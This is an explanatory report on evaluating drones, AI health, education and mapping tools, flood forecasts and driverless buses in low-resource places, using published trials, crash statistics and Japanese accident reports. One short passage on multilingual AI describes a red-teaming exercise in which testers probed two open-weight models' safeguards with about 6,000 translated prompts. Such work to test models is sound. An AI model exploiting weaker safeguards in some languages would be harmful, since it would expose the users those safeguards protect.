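A drone that crashes in an empty valley may lie there for days with a damaged lithium battery and blood samples on board, while people would see a crash in a city within a minute. In June 2021, an Amazon test drone crashed in Oregon and started a fire that burned about 25 acres. The formula for ground risk leaves out such fires, which are a greater danger when drones fly over dry grassland than over pavement. A county with hot summers might suspend flights on days of high fire danger, as it would suspend stubble burning.

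Slow recovery also loses evidence. If nobody finds the wreck, the company may never learn why the drone crashed, even though every other drone in the fleet may have the same fault. The drone should send its position and recent flight data before it hits the ground, or carry a beacon that works without a mobile signal. The contract should state who retrieves the wreck, within how many hours, and who pays the farmer if a field burns.

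### Rules for flights beyond the operator's sight

A delivery service is useful only if its drones can fly where the operator cannot see them. In the United States, companies still need individual waivers or exemptions to do this. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a general rule, Part 108, in August 2025. The final version was still under White House review on December 3, 2026, four days before its legal deadline, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

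The proposal would require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to yield to drones in some circumstances. It would exempt aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, those in the controlled airspace around busier airports, and those over the most densely populated land, but not those over ordinary farmland. The rule would therefore shift responsibility for avoiding a collision to the crop-duster's pilot, who has little chance of seeing the drone.

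Requiring every aircraft to carry a broadcasting device would address much of this problem, and portable devices are fairly cheap. The FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January 2026. Ryan adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for avoiding collisions between drones and crewed aircraft. Until that is settled, the county should ask for a drone that gives way to all other aircraft, whatever the final rule permits.

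In the EU, a national aviation authority usually approves such flights one operation at a time using SORA, so low population density reduces what the operator has to prove. In sparsely populated areas, an operator with a suitable drone can instead declare that it meets a standard set of conditions and start flying. But it must keep uninvolved people off the ground below, and the drone may go only 1 km from the pilot, or 2 km with observers watching the airspace. This range is enough for inspecting a dam but too short for delivering medicine to a clinic 20 miles away.

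Under Rwanda's performance-based rules, the government sets the level of safety a mission must reach, and the operator has to show how it will reach it. The number of people under a particular route affects its assessed risk, but there is no general concession for rural land, which makes sense in a country with so little empty land. This flexible approach requires skilled officials and time. Zipline's negotiations with the Rwandan aviation authority lasted 12 months, according to the review by Adjei-Banuah and colleagues.

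## Judging AI services where data and connections are poor

A clinic that receives blood by drone may also use software that reads eye photographs or checks a diagnosis. This software can miss a disease or suggest the wrong medicine, and the staff may never find out. A health ministry, school or flood agency should ask where the developer tested an AI service and on whom, because a developer can truthfully report accuracy above 90% after testing its model only on good photographs.

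### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment often saves sight. When Google brought its screening model to Thailand, the country had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, who could take ten weeks to reply. Google's model could produce a result in under ten minutes, and it was over 90% accurate in the laboratory.

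Researchers had tested the model on 25,326 images from Thailand's own screening programme, but they analysed only gradable images, meaning photographs clear enough to read. The test therefore left out the bad photographs that Thai clinics produce every day.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics and found that the model required better images than the clinics could easily supply. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that nurses often had to photograph dozens of patients quickly in poor light, and that the model rejected over a fifth of the images. Staff told those patients to come back, which is hard for someone who can't take another day off work. Each image also took 60 to 90 seconds to upload when the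 connection was working. With one photograph per eye, uploads for 50 patients would take 100 to 150 minutes.

Rejecting a blurred photograph is safer than guessing. But an accuracy figure that leaves out the rejected photographs overstates how much disease the service finds:

share of disease found = *g* × *s* + (1 − *g*) × *r*

Here *g* is the share of patients with the disease whose photographs the model accepts, *s* is the share of those patients it detects, and *r* is the share of the rejected patients who return and get the right diagnosis. If the model accepts photographs from 79% of patients with the disease and detects 90% of those patients, and half of the rejected patients return and get the right diagnosis, the service finds about 82% of cases. If nobody returns, it finds 71%. A darker room or a better-trained photographer could improve these figures without any change to the model.

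Rich countries also have trouble getting usable images. MDedge reports an American comparison in which 42.5% of retinal photographs taken by medical assistants in primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% of those taken by a trained photographer in specialty clinics. The two groups of patients may also have differed, but a ministry should budget for training as well as software.

The best later evidence is encouraging. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022) tested a model on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The model was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. Retina specialists re-read every image as a safeguard, so the study does not show what would happen without this check.

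The service referred 31.5% of these patients, some only because their images could not be graded. If Thailand screened all 4.5 million people once a year and referred them at that rate, it would make about 1.4 million referrals a year, or 7,000 for each retinal specialist. Some patients could see another kind of eye doctor, but reading the images faster would not help the rest much if they then waited a year for treatment.

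The practical problems also persisted. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports that 8% to 39% of images were rejected in Thailand, so a national average would be a poor guide for any one clinic. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the 2022 study, notes that there were still no proven solutions for slow internet or for difficulties with cameras and their operators. Google says the model has now supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide, but that count doesn't show how many people kept their sight.

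### A second opinion in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda's AI Consult uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to check the officer's notes during the visit, but the officer makes every decision. It shows a green tick if it detects no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, or a red warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

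*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large study, which Penda and OpenAI ran and OpenAI paid for. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics, and the researchers compared nearly 40,000 visits. Independent doctors then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

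The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from 55% to 48%. This is a useful gain, but many errors remain. The doctors judged only written records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the ratings more than the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

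*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a second trial, designed to measure what happened to patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Kenyan researchers led the work with British colleagues and three Penda staff, and the health organisation PATH sponsored it. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

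Failures occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, the researchers estimated that the tool cut the odds of failure by 23%, with a plausible range from a 45% cut to an 8% increase. The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions partly because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and only 9% of the others, so anything unusual about that clinic would distort the raw comparison.

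The tool may therefore prevent as many as 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause as many as one. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures but not a small benefit. Detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, so no single district could detect them with its own trial.

In the trial, expert doctors also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. By the end of the earlier study, about 35% of visits initially triggered a red warning. At that rate, with 1,000 visits a day and one warning in each visit that triggered any, clinicians would receive bad advice about roughly 15 patients a day and would have to recognize it. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the warnings and ignored 23%. The experts thought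 most of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

Both studies took place in urban private clinics that had used electronic records for years and audited their care regularly. A rural public clinic might benefit more because its care has more room to improve, or less if it keeps paper notes or has no laboratory to run the tests the tool recommends. At first, the tool recommended tests that Penda's clinics could not do, and Penda had to rewrite the tool's instructions. Another clinic would need its own list of available tests and medicines.

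Penda also found a connection problem only after launch. When many clinicians used the tool at once, answers came too late to be useful. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Penda had already chosen a fast model over ones that reason longer, so a clinic with a slow connection might have to accept a weaker model or late advice.

The software itself cost about four cents per patient. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the product was outside its remit, so a ministry shouldn't assume that another authority has already checked such a tool.

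### A mathematics tutor in Sierra Leone

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial that Google ran with Fab AI, an education organisation, in 12 government-supported schools in Port Loko District. The Gates Foundation helped fund the trial, which involved 1,763 students in 48 grade 7 and 8 classrooms. Half the classrooms, chosen at random, used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Each pair of students shared a tablet or computer while the teacher moved around the room. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, set the tests and scored them without knowing which classrooms had used Gemini.

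Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more in the Gemini classrooms, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The plausible range is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Stronger students gained most:

| Students | Estimated effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation above average at the start | +0.45 |
| Average at the start | +0.25 |
| One standard deviation below average at the start | +0.06 |
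| Grade 8 | +0.35 |
| Grade 7 | −0.08 |

The small loss in grade 7 was statistically significant, but it came from only 16 classrooms. A ministry that wants to help children who are behind should still treat it as a warning and test the tutor with those children before buying it for everyone.

Throughout the trial, each school also had a field monitor who charged the tablets and fixed technical faults. In discussions with 16 to 20 teachers afterwards, nine mentioned internet or power failures. One said the internet usually went off until the monitor intervened. The trial therefore tested Gemini together with tablets, trained teachers and a technician on site, and its result may not hold for a ministry that buys only the software.

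The comparison classrooms had ordinary lessons without tablets, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the tutor from the effect of working in pairs on a new device. It also does not show whether the gain lasts. Google switched the students from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.0 Pro after six weeks, so nobody can attribute the result to one version.

### Languages with little training data

Most of a language model's training text is in a few languages, and the model can be less accurate in others. In *MMLU-ProX*, Xuan and colleagues (2025) asked 36 models the same questions in 29 languages and found gaps of up to 24% between languages with plenty of training text and those with little. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores of about 91% in Spanish, 88% in Swahili and 81% in Yoruba on a translated test of general knowledge, so a Yoruba speaker would get about twice as many wrong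 answers as a Spanish speaker. Newer models may have narrowed this gap.

Safeguards also varied in strength between languages and types of harm in a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Testers from several countries tried over 6,000 translated prompts on two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. AI graders didn't always agree with human reviewers, so a fluent speaker should check at least some of the answers in any local test.

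In Sierra Leone, weak readers of English gained about as much from the tutor as stronger readers did. But one teacher described children with reading difficulties calling for help from all sides. Another reported that Gemini explained the laws of indices in Krio, the country's most widely spoken language. That is promising, but one lesson isn't enough to tell how often such explanations are right.

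### Mapping damage from satellite images

After a flood or hurricane, relief agencies use satellite images to find damaged buildings. *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery*, by Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli, introduces RWDS, a set of tests that measure how well detection software works on images unlike its training data. One test takes software trained on flooded areas in India and runs it on flooded areas in the United States, and vice versa. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how well the software both finds buildings and labels their damage.

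| Detector | US floods, trained in US | US floods, trained in India | Indian floods, trained in India | Indian floods, trained in US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 25.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| DINO | 30.8 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Grounding DINO | 31.3 | 10.8 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| GLIP | 30.7 | 11.9 | 6.7 | 3.3 |

The object detector Faster R-CNN lost 93% of its score on images of American floods when it had trained only on images of Indian ones. Even detectors trained on the Indian images scored poorly on them, so unfamiliarity only partly explains the low scores there. In a separate test, six detectors trained in one climate zone lost 36% to 49% of their accuracy in the tropics, 7% to 25% in dry regions and 41% to 56% in temperate ones.

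Grounding DINO and GLIP usually performed best. Their developers had first trained them on large, varied collections of images with text, which probably helped them recognize a wider range of buildings. Training on more varied disaster images also helped, but unevenly. Training GLIP on images of three other hurricanes instead of one raised its score for Hurricane Florence from 19.0 to 30.7, but its score for Hurricane Matthew stayed near 1.

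The same researchers tested a simpler task, assigning satellite images to categories, in *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification under Spatial Domain Shift across Geographic Regions* (Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli, 2025). Their dataset, DSGR, addresses the shortage of images from regions such as Africa and Oceania. Methods designed for unfamiliar places performed poorly. Ordinary training, which just minimizes the average error on the training images, did better than recent methods of this kind when the researchers combined it with CLIP, a model trained on a huge range of captioned pictures.

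A mapping agency in Malawi or Fiji could therefore start with a broadly trained model before paying for a special method. But it can't assume that accuracy measured in India or Florida will hold locally. It needs its own labelled images, with whole districts kept out of training and used only for testing. It also needs people on the ground to check some of the buildings that the software marks as undamaged, because relief teams may never visit a village that the map wrongly shows as intact.

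### Forecasting floods on rivers without gauges

Flood forecasting shows that training data from other countries can sometimes replace local data. A conventional forecaster adjusts a model of a river until its output matches past gauge measurements. Many rivers in poorer countries have no gauge, so forecasters have no measurements to use for this adjustment.

Nearing and colleagues (2024), in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, trained one model on records from 5,680 gauges around the world. The model predicts river flow from recent and forecast weather and from facts about the land that drains into the river, such as its area, slope and soil. The researchers tested it on gauges they had left out of training, to simulate rivers that had never been measured. Its forecasts of extreme floods up to five days ahead were about as reliable as the leading global system's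 same-day estimates, or better.

The method works because water obeys the same physics everywhere. Rain on steep, wet clay runs off quickly in both Norway and Nepal, so a given set of conditions produces similar runoff from place to place. Global weather data and satellite maps also supply the inputs where there is no gauge. No comparable law makes driving customs on gravel roads or the stock of medicines in clinics similar from place to place.

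Pooling records from many rivers also provides examples of rare events. A flood that comes once in 50 years may be missing from one river's records, but 5,680 rivers would together have about 114 such floods a year.

The flood forecasting method works less well where a river's flow depends on something missing from the data. For example, an upstream dam may release water on a dry day. If the river has no gauge, there are no measurements to reveal the error. The agency can paint a height scale on a bridge and ask someone nearby to read it twice a day in the rainy season. It can also compare past forecasts with satellite images and with the floods residents remember. The agency should also check whether warnings still reach people when a storm has knocked out the phone masts.

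### A two-week test in the place of use

A clinic can find many of the common problems by testing the service for two weeks before relying on it. The people who will use the service should do the testing, because developers are unusually good at operating their own products. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the lab. Volunteers who asked the chatbots for help got worse results than with a Google search because of how they phrased their questions.

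For eye screening, the clinic's own nurses should use its own camera in the usual room, on its busiest day as well as a quiet one. They should include every patient who would normally have the test, and record:

- how many photographs the model rejects, and whether a second attempt works
- how long each patient waits, from the first photograph to the answer
- how often the connection or the power fails
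- how many patients with a rejected photograph or a referral get to the next appointment

With 200 patients, a measured rejection rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to decide whether the room needs better blinds. But 200 patients would be far too few to show that the model rarely misses serious disease, since only a handful of them may have it.

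During these two weeks the software's advice should not affect anyone's care. Penda's tool has a shadow mode that records the advice without showing it to the clinician. A local doctor can then compare the advice with what the clinician did, and check whether it calls for medicines the pharmacy doesn't stock or tests that nobody nearby can run. For a service that answers in a local language, a fluent speaker should write some of the questions with the spelling and mixed languages people use, instead of translating them from English.

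On one of the days, the clinic should unplug the router without warning and see what the staff do. They need a written plan for a short failure and another for a long one:

| Service | Connection fails for an hour | Connection fails for a week |
|---|---|---|
| Eye screening | Store the photographs and phone patients with the results | Send the photographs to a specialist on a memory card |
| Consultation aid | Use printed treatment guidelines | Have a senior colleague review difficult cases |
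| School tutor | Switch to a paper exercise prepared beforehand | Return to ordinary lessons |
| Flood warning | Use the last forecast and read the height scale at the bridge | Post observers upstream with radios |

Some models can run on a laptop without a connection, which removes much of the problem. These models are usually smaller than the online version, so the clinic would have to test them separately. Staff also need to keep practising the old method, because a nurse who hasn't judged a retinal photograph for two years will be slow when the connection fails. The clinic could set aside one day a month to work without the software.

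## Deciding how much local evidence is enough, and what to watch afterwards

Two weeks is long enough to count rejected photographs, because a busy clinic produces some every day. Serious crashes are much rarer, so a driverless service can run for years without one and still be more dangerous than the drivers it replaces. Suppose a small country's transport ministry has tested a foreign company's cars on local roads and must decide how much driving is enough. The company is offering 50 cars that would each drive 60,000 km a year, for a yearly total of 3 million km.

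### What a clean record proves

Suppose the cars have driven *n* km without a certain kind of event. If such events happen at random, at an average rate of *r* per km, the chance of seeing none is *e*^(−*rn*). That chance drops to 5% when *rn* is about 3, and any higher rate would make the clean record even less likely. The ministry can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that

rate < 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, a first million km with no incidents shows only that the incident rate is probably below 3 per million km, which could still be several times local drivers' rate.

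Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research institute RAND. They used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the 275 million miles that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* quotes from the report. The ministry's 50 cars would need about 148 years to drive that distance, which is about 443 million km. They would need about 103 years if the comparison were with the 2024 death rate on American rural roads, which is higher and so takes less driving to beat.

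275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Cars that killed people at half the human rate would still have a 78% chance of causing at least one death in 275 million miles, and so failing the test.

Proving a definite improvement takes much longer. RAND estimated that showing a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles, or about 2,700 years for the ministry's fleet. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this estimate and similar ones use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes confidence limits for zero to ten fatal crashes instead. The objection does not apply to the 275 million figure, which comes from the exact chance of seeing no deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show beforehand that a system is safe enough in terms of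 deaths and injuries, so the ministry has to count something else as well.

### Events common enough to count

Injury crashes are dozens of times as common as deaths. If local drivers have 0.6 injury crashes per million km, the fleet must drive 5 million km without one to show that it does better. That takes 20 months, which is slow but possible.

Hard braking is even more common. If a car brakes hard once every 500 km, the fleet produces about 500 events a month, enough to detect a change of 20%. But the count can overstate or understate the danger. The Iowa shuttle braked hard for dust it had raised itself, and hit nothing. The count also misses cases where a car fails to detect a cow and so doesn't brake. Before using hard braking as a substitute for crashes, the ministry would need to know how often it leads to a crash on the ministry's own roads. Counting how often cars leave their lane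 or pass within half a metre of a person would measure the danger more directly.

Scenario tests create the rare situation on purpose. The rule of three applies to attempts as well as distances, so 300 attempts without a failure put the failure rate below 1%, and 3,000 put it below 0.1%. Two cars meeting every two minutes on a closed gravel road could complete 3,000 meetings in 100 hours. The tests should vary the oncoming vehicle, the bend, the light and the wetness of the road, because repeating one easy meeting 3,000 times would show little about how the car handles harder ones.

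An accident at a Japanese hot-spring resort showed the need for such tests. On November 9, 2026, the first day of public service, a Korean-built self-driving bus in Kinosaki Onsen detected a large oncoming truck, steered left to avoid it and scraped a stone wall, according to The Machine Record's *An autonomous bus struck a stone wall on its first day*. None of the eight people aboard was hurt, but the city suspended the trial. Kobe Shimbun's *城崎の自動運転バス 年内の運行再開困難 豊岡市* (2026) reported on December 5 that the city thought it would be difficult to restart in 2026.

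Simulation can cover far more miles than any fleet. *TeraSim* (2025) points out that simulators built on predefined scenarios struggle to estimate real crash rates, and presents one that generates continuous traffic. In about 6,000 simulated episodes, the planning part of Autoware, the open-source program that the Ohio team also used, crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as a human driver. The simulator gave the planner perfect information about its surroundings, so the result leaves out failures caused by ice, dust or a missed pedestrian.

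A result that bad is a good reason to keep a planner off the road, but a good result would be a weaker reason to approve one, because the simulated drivers may not behave like the ministry's.

### Building a local baseline

These counts mean little without a local baseline, and published averages are a poor substitute. *TeraSim* uses 1.86 crashes per million miles for human drivers, *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives 2.1 from national police reports, and the insurers' study of Waymo used 4.06 for human drivers in the company's cities. These rates cover different places and kinds of crash, so a company could make the same system look more than twice as safe by choosing the highest rate instead of the lowest.

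The ministry can build its own baseline from crash records and traffic counts on the roads the service would use. Suppose people drive 50 million km a year on those roads and have 18 injury crashes, 12 involving two vehicles and six involving one. That makes 30 crashed vehicles. The rate is then 0.36 crashes per million km, or 0.6 crashed vehicles per million km. The second figure is the right baseline because a driverless car's record includes every crash the car is in, whoever caused it. Using 0.36 would make the driverless cars look much worse than they are.

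One year of records contains only 30 crashed vehicles, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.86. Five years of records would narrow that range to about 0.5 to 0.7. Police records also miss some injuries. If half never reach the police, the real baseline is 1.2, and comparing the police-recorded rate with the rate of a company that reports every injury would again be unfair to the company. Hospital and insurance records can help estimate the missing share.

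The ministry also has to decide whom to compare the cars with. The average for all drivers includes drunk drivers and people in 20-year-old cars without airbags. But the realistic alternative to a driverless taxi may be a new minibus with a trained driver, which would probably also be safer than average. In Waymo's cities, the choice of comparison made little difference. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general over 25.3 million miles, and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars. The difference between the two comparisons could be much larger in a country with an old vehicle fleet.

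### How far Waymo's record reaches

Waymo has the strongest foreign record. In the newest comparison, from September 2026, it reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a difference of 841 crashes. These figures imply that its cars had about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Injury crashes were 93% lower for pedestrians, 86% lower for cyclists and 82% lower for motorcyclists.

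This is good evidence, and it has held up as the mileage grew. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), an analysis of crash types, reports that a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million miles found an 80% reduction in injury crashes. A gap that size over 270 million miles is very unlikely to be due to chance.

All of those miles were in five large metropolitan areas. Waymo says its human benchmarks are for surface streets, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider it a limitation that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. More miles on the same streets would make the estimate for those streets more precise but would add almost no information about gravel roads.

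The mix of crashes also differs. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* reports that Waymo's largest reduction, over 56.7 million miles, was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Single-vehicle crashes also fell. On rural American roads, most deaths involve a vehicle leaving its lane or the road, so the largest reduction was in a type of crash that accounts for fewer deaths there.

An invented example shows how much the mix of crash types can matter. Suppose a system prevents 95% of intersection crashes and 50% of crashes in which a vehicle leaves the road. In a city where 60% of crashes happen at intersections and 40% involve leaving the road, it prevents 77% of all crashes. In a rural district where 30% happen at intersections and 70% involve leaving the road, it prevents about 64%. But if the cars cannot detect the edge of a gravel road and leave it twice as often as human drivers do, the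 system has about 40% more crashes than local drivers. The ministry cannot tell from city data which of these rural results to expect.

### Counting a foreign record at a discount

It would be wasteful to ignore the foreign record, and reckless to treat it as local. A compromise is to count only part of it:

combined rate = (*w* × foreign crashes + local crashes) / (*w* × foreign km + local km)

Here *w* is the weight, between 0 and 1. Suppose the company had 40 injury crashes in 100 million km abroad, or 0.4 per million km. In the ministry's country, it had 3 in its first 3 million km, or 1.0 per million km. At a weight of 5%, the foreign record counts as 2 crashes in 5 million km. Adding the local figures gives 5 crashes in 8 million km, or 0.63 per million km.

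| Weight of foreign record | Counts as | Combined rate per million km | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Nothing | 1.00 | 0.2–2.9 |
| 1% | 0.4 crashes in 1 million km | 0.85 | 0.2–2.3 |
| 5% | 2 crashes in 5 million km | 0.63 | 0.2–1.5 |
| 20% | 8 crashes in 20 million km | 0.48 | 0.2–0.9 |
| 100% | 40 crashes in 100 million km | 0.42 | 0.3–0.6 |

With a local baseline of 0.6, the cars look worse than local drivers at weights below 6% and better at weights above it. Judging by the ranges, though, the ministry can more or less rule out that the cars are worse only if it treats the two countries as identical.

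The weight is a judgement about how alike the places are, and one reasonable person could choose 2% where another chose 20%. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* addresses the same problem for insurers pricing a system that moves into new conditions. The ministry should choose the weight before it sees the local results, because anyone who has seen them could pick a weight that gives the answer they want. It should also publish the whole table, so that people who disagree with the weight can find the row for the one they would have chosen.

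A separate weight for each kind of road is easier to defend than a single weight for all of them. Kilometres on foreign highways might count at 30% towards local highways and not at all towards gravel roads. Separating them makes clear how little local evidence there is. If a tenth of the 3 million local km were on gravel and none of the crashes happened there, the rule of three would only put the crash rate on gravel below 10 per million km.

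The local results can also show that the foreign record doesn't apply. If the foreign rate of 0.4 crashes per million km held locally, the ministry would expect 1.2 crashes in 3 million km, and would see three or more about 12% of the time, so three crashes are a mild warning. Six or more would happen by chance about once in 650 times. If that happens, the ministry should stop counting the foreign record until it knows why.

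### Does waiting cost lives?

Requiring years of local driving before release can lead to more deaths. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared releasing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in most of the futures they modelled. Some of those lives would be saved immediately, and others later because, as RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* explains, cars in widespread use would cover more miles and improve much faster.

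The argument is sound if the cars are already safer than the people they replace, but the ministry doesn't know whether they are. A system that is 10% safer than human drivers in Phoenix could be 30% more dangerous than them on the ministry's roads, and early release would then cause more deaths from the first day. The point about learning is also weaker for a small fleet. Fifty cars drive as far in a year as Waymo's fleet did in about three days when it was covering 4 million miles a week. They would do little to improve the software in general, though they might be the only source of data on local customs.

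Suppose officials think there is a 70% chance that the cars would have 30% fewer injury crashes than local drivers, and a 30% chance that they would have twice as many. Local drivers would have 1.8 injury crashes a year over the distance the fleet covers. Ten years of full service would then prevent an expected 3.8 crashes and add an expected 5.4, so refusing looks better. But if the ministry could recognize that the cars were more dangerous and withdraw them after two years, the expected added crashes would fall to about 1.1, and releasing the cars would be better. Being able to withdraw the cars can therefore matter more than another year of tests.

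### Releasing the cars in stages

A staged release limits the damage while evidence builds up. For the 50 cars it might look like this:

| Stage | Cars and roads | Condition for the next stage | Reason to pause at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed road | 2 cars with safety drivers | 3,000 varied meetings without a failure | Any collision |
| Supervised | 5 cars with safety drivers on every planned road, no passengers | A full winter, and 100,000 km in which no driver had to prevent a collision | The same dangerous error twice |
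| Limited service | 10 driverless cars on paved roads in daylight | A year with no more than one injury crash | An injury the car caused, or a sensor fault it failed to detect |
| Full service | 50 driverless cars, with gravel added last | Yearly review | The same, or six injury crashes in two years |

The ministry can check the six-crash rule in advance. The fleet drives 6 million km in two years. If the cars were twice as dangerous as local drivers, the ministry would expect 7.2 injury crashes, with a 72% chance of reaching six. If the cars were 30% safer, it would expect 2.5 injury crashes, with a 4% chance of stopping a good service by mistake. Even with these errors, the release in the earlier example would prevent about 3.7 crashes over ten years and add about 2.3.

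Lowering the limit to four would catch more bad systems but also stop many more good ones. Checking the totals every week and stopping at the first bad run would also raise the number of false alarms. Officials have to choose the limit before the service opens, because after a crash the company will want to explain it away and newspapers will call for the cars to be removed.

A pause also needs conditions for ending it. Komatsu, a Japanese city, handled one methodically after a bus touched a kerb on May 13, 2026, while automation was steering. Nobody was hurt. The city's *自動運転バスの縁石との接触事故の調査結果及び運行再開について* (2026) describes how investigators analysed the bus's logs, inspected the steering from the wheel to the tyres, and re-enacted the accident at the depot and then at the station where it happened. The city published its findings and the plan to resume on July 28, eleven weeks after the accident.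 That is a long time for a scraped panel, but another vehicle ran the route meanwhile, and the city looked for the cause before restarting.

### When one accident stops the whole service

Eiheiji's driverless carts, the first Level 4 service in Japan, had been running for five months when one hit the pedal of a parked bicycle at about 4 km/h on October 29, 2023. The Japan Times (2023) reports that the cart detected the impact and made an emergency stop, and none of its four passengers was hurt. Its camera had failed to recognize the bicycle, although its other sensor unit had detected it. The town suspended the service, which was due to close for the winter anyway, and restarted it in March 2024 with better image recognition.

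The accident is very weak evidence of how often such carts crash. Arab News' *Problems found in 1st year of level 4 self-driving service in Japan* (2024) reports that the carts ran on a 2 km route on weekends and holidays only, which comes to about 50 days before the accident. If we assume ten round trips a day, they had covered 2,000 km. One accident in that distance is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one every 360 km, which would be unacceptable, to one every 79,000 km, which might be acceptable for bumps at walking pace. Five months without an accident would hardly have been more informative, since the rule of three would only have put the rate below one every 670 km.

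The service did not last long enough to settle the question. It closed on March 31, 2026, as Momota (2026), in *まさかの休止！*, reports.

A more serious accident happened on April 12, 2026, in Yahiko, a village in Niigata prefecture, when the village's self-driving bus hit and injured two pedestrians. The bus used driver assistance with an operator aboard. According to the village's account in Particle.news' *Yahiko Suspends Autonomous Shuttle After Crash That Injured Two*, the bus detected people ahead and stopped about 55 m away, and the operator then switched to manual driving to steer past them and hit them from behind. OECD's *Pedestrians Injured in Autonomous Bus Accident in Yahiko, Japan* (2026) attributes the accident to possible human error.

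No software failure would be recorded here, despite two injuries. Injuries are the better measure for a ministry, because the automation created the handover in which the accident happened. MLIT's *地域コミッティ向け事故事例紹介* (2025), a collection of cases from Japan's transport ministry, includes a similar error. An operator steered round a parked vehicle and tried to switch the automation back on. It did not engage, the operator failed to notice, and the bus hit a roadside structure with nobody steering.

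Yahiko's service has been closed for almost eight months, and the village has not decided whether to resume it. The Machine Record's *Yahiko Village autonomous bus Miko-pyon-go collided with two pedestrians in April 2026* describes a draft report that a village-appointed committee discussed on November 26. The draft criticizes the risk assessment, the training for manual driving, the unclear division of duties with the contractor, and a culture that put showing results ahead of safety. The bus had already had two accidents. The report is due before the village assembly on December 8.

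Unlike a large operator, a village with one bus usually cannot keep its service running while it investigates a minor crash, so its residents need a replacement driver on call from the first day. The village should also have looked harder at the two earlier accidents. They were too few to estimate an accident rate, but either might have led someone to question the training before anyone was hurt.

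We can often learn more from a crash about its cause than about how often such crashes happen. On August 29, 2025, a self-driving bus on a trial run in Hachioji, in western Tokyo, suddenly steered left at about 20 km/h and hit a tree. Three of the 15 people aboard had minor injuries. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *八王子市（高尾地区）における自動運転バスの衝突事故* (2025) traces the accident to a design flaw that let the software read an outdated target position and turn back towards it, while the collision-avoidance function failed to act. The flaw had been there since development, and investigators found it after the crash and reproduced it in simulation.

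The crash happened even though that model of bus had already received Level 4 approval elsewhere and a driver was aboard. Finding one software fault like this justifies stopping every bus with the same software, however good its record, because they all have the fault and chance determines only when it shows up.

### When the software changes

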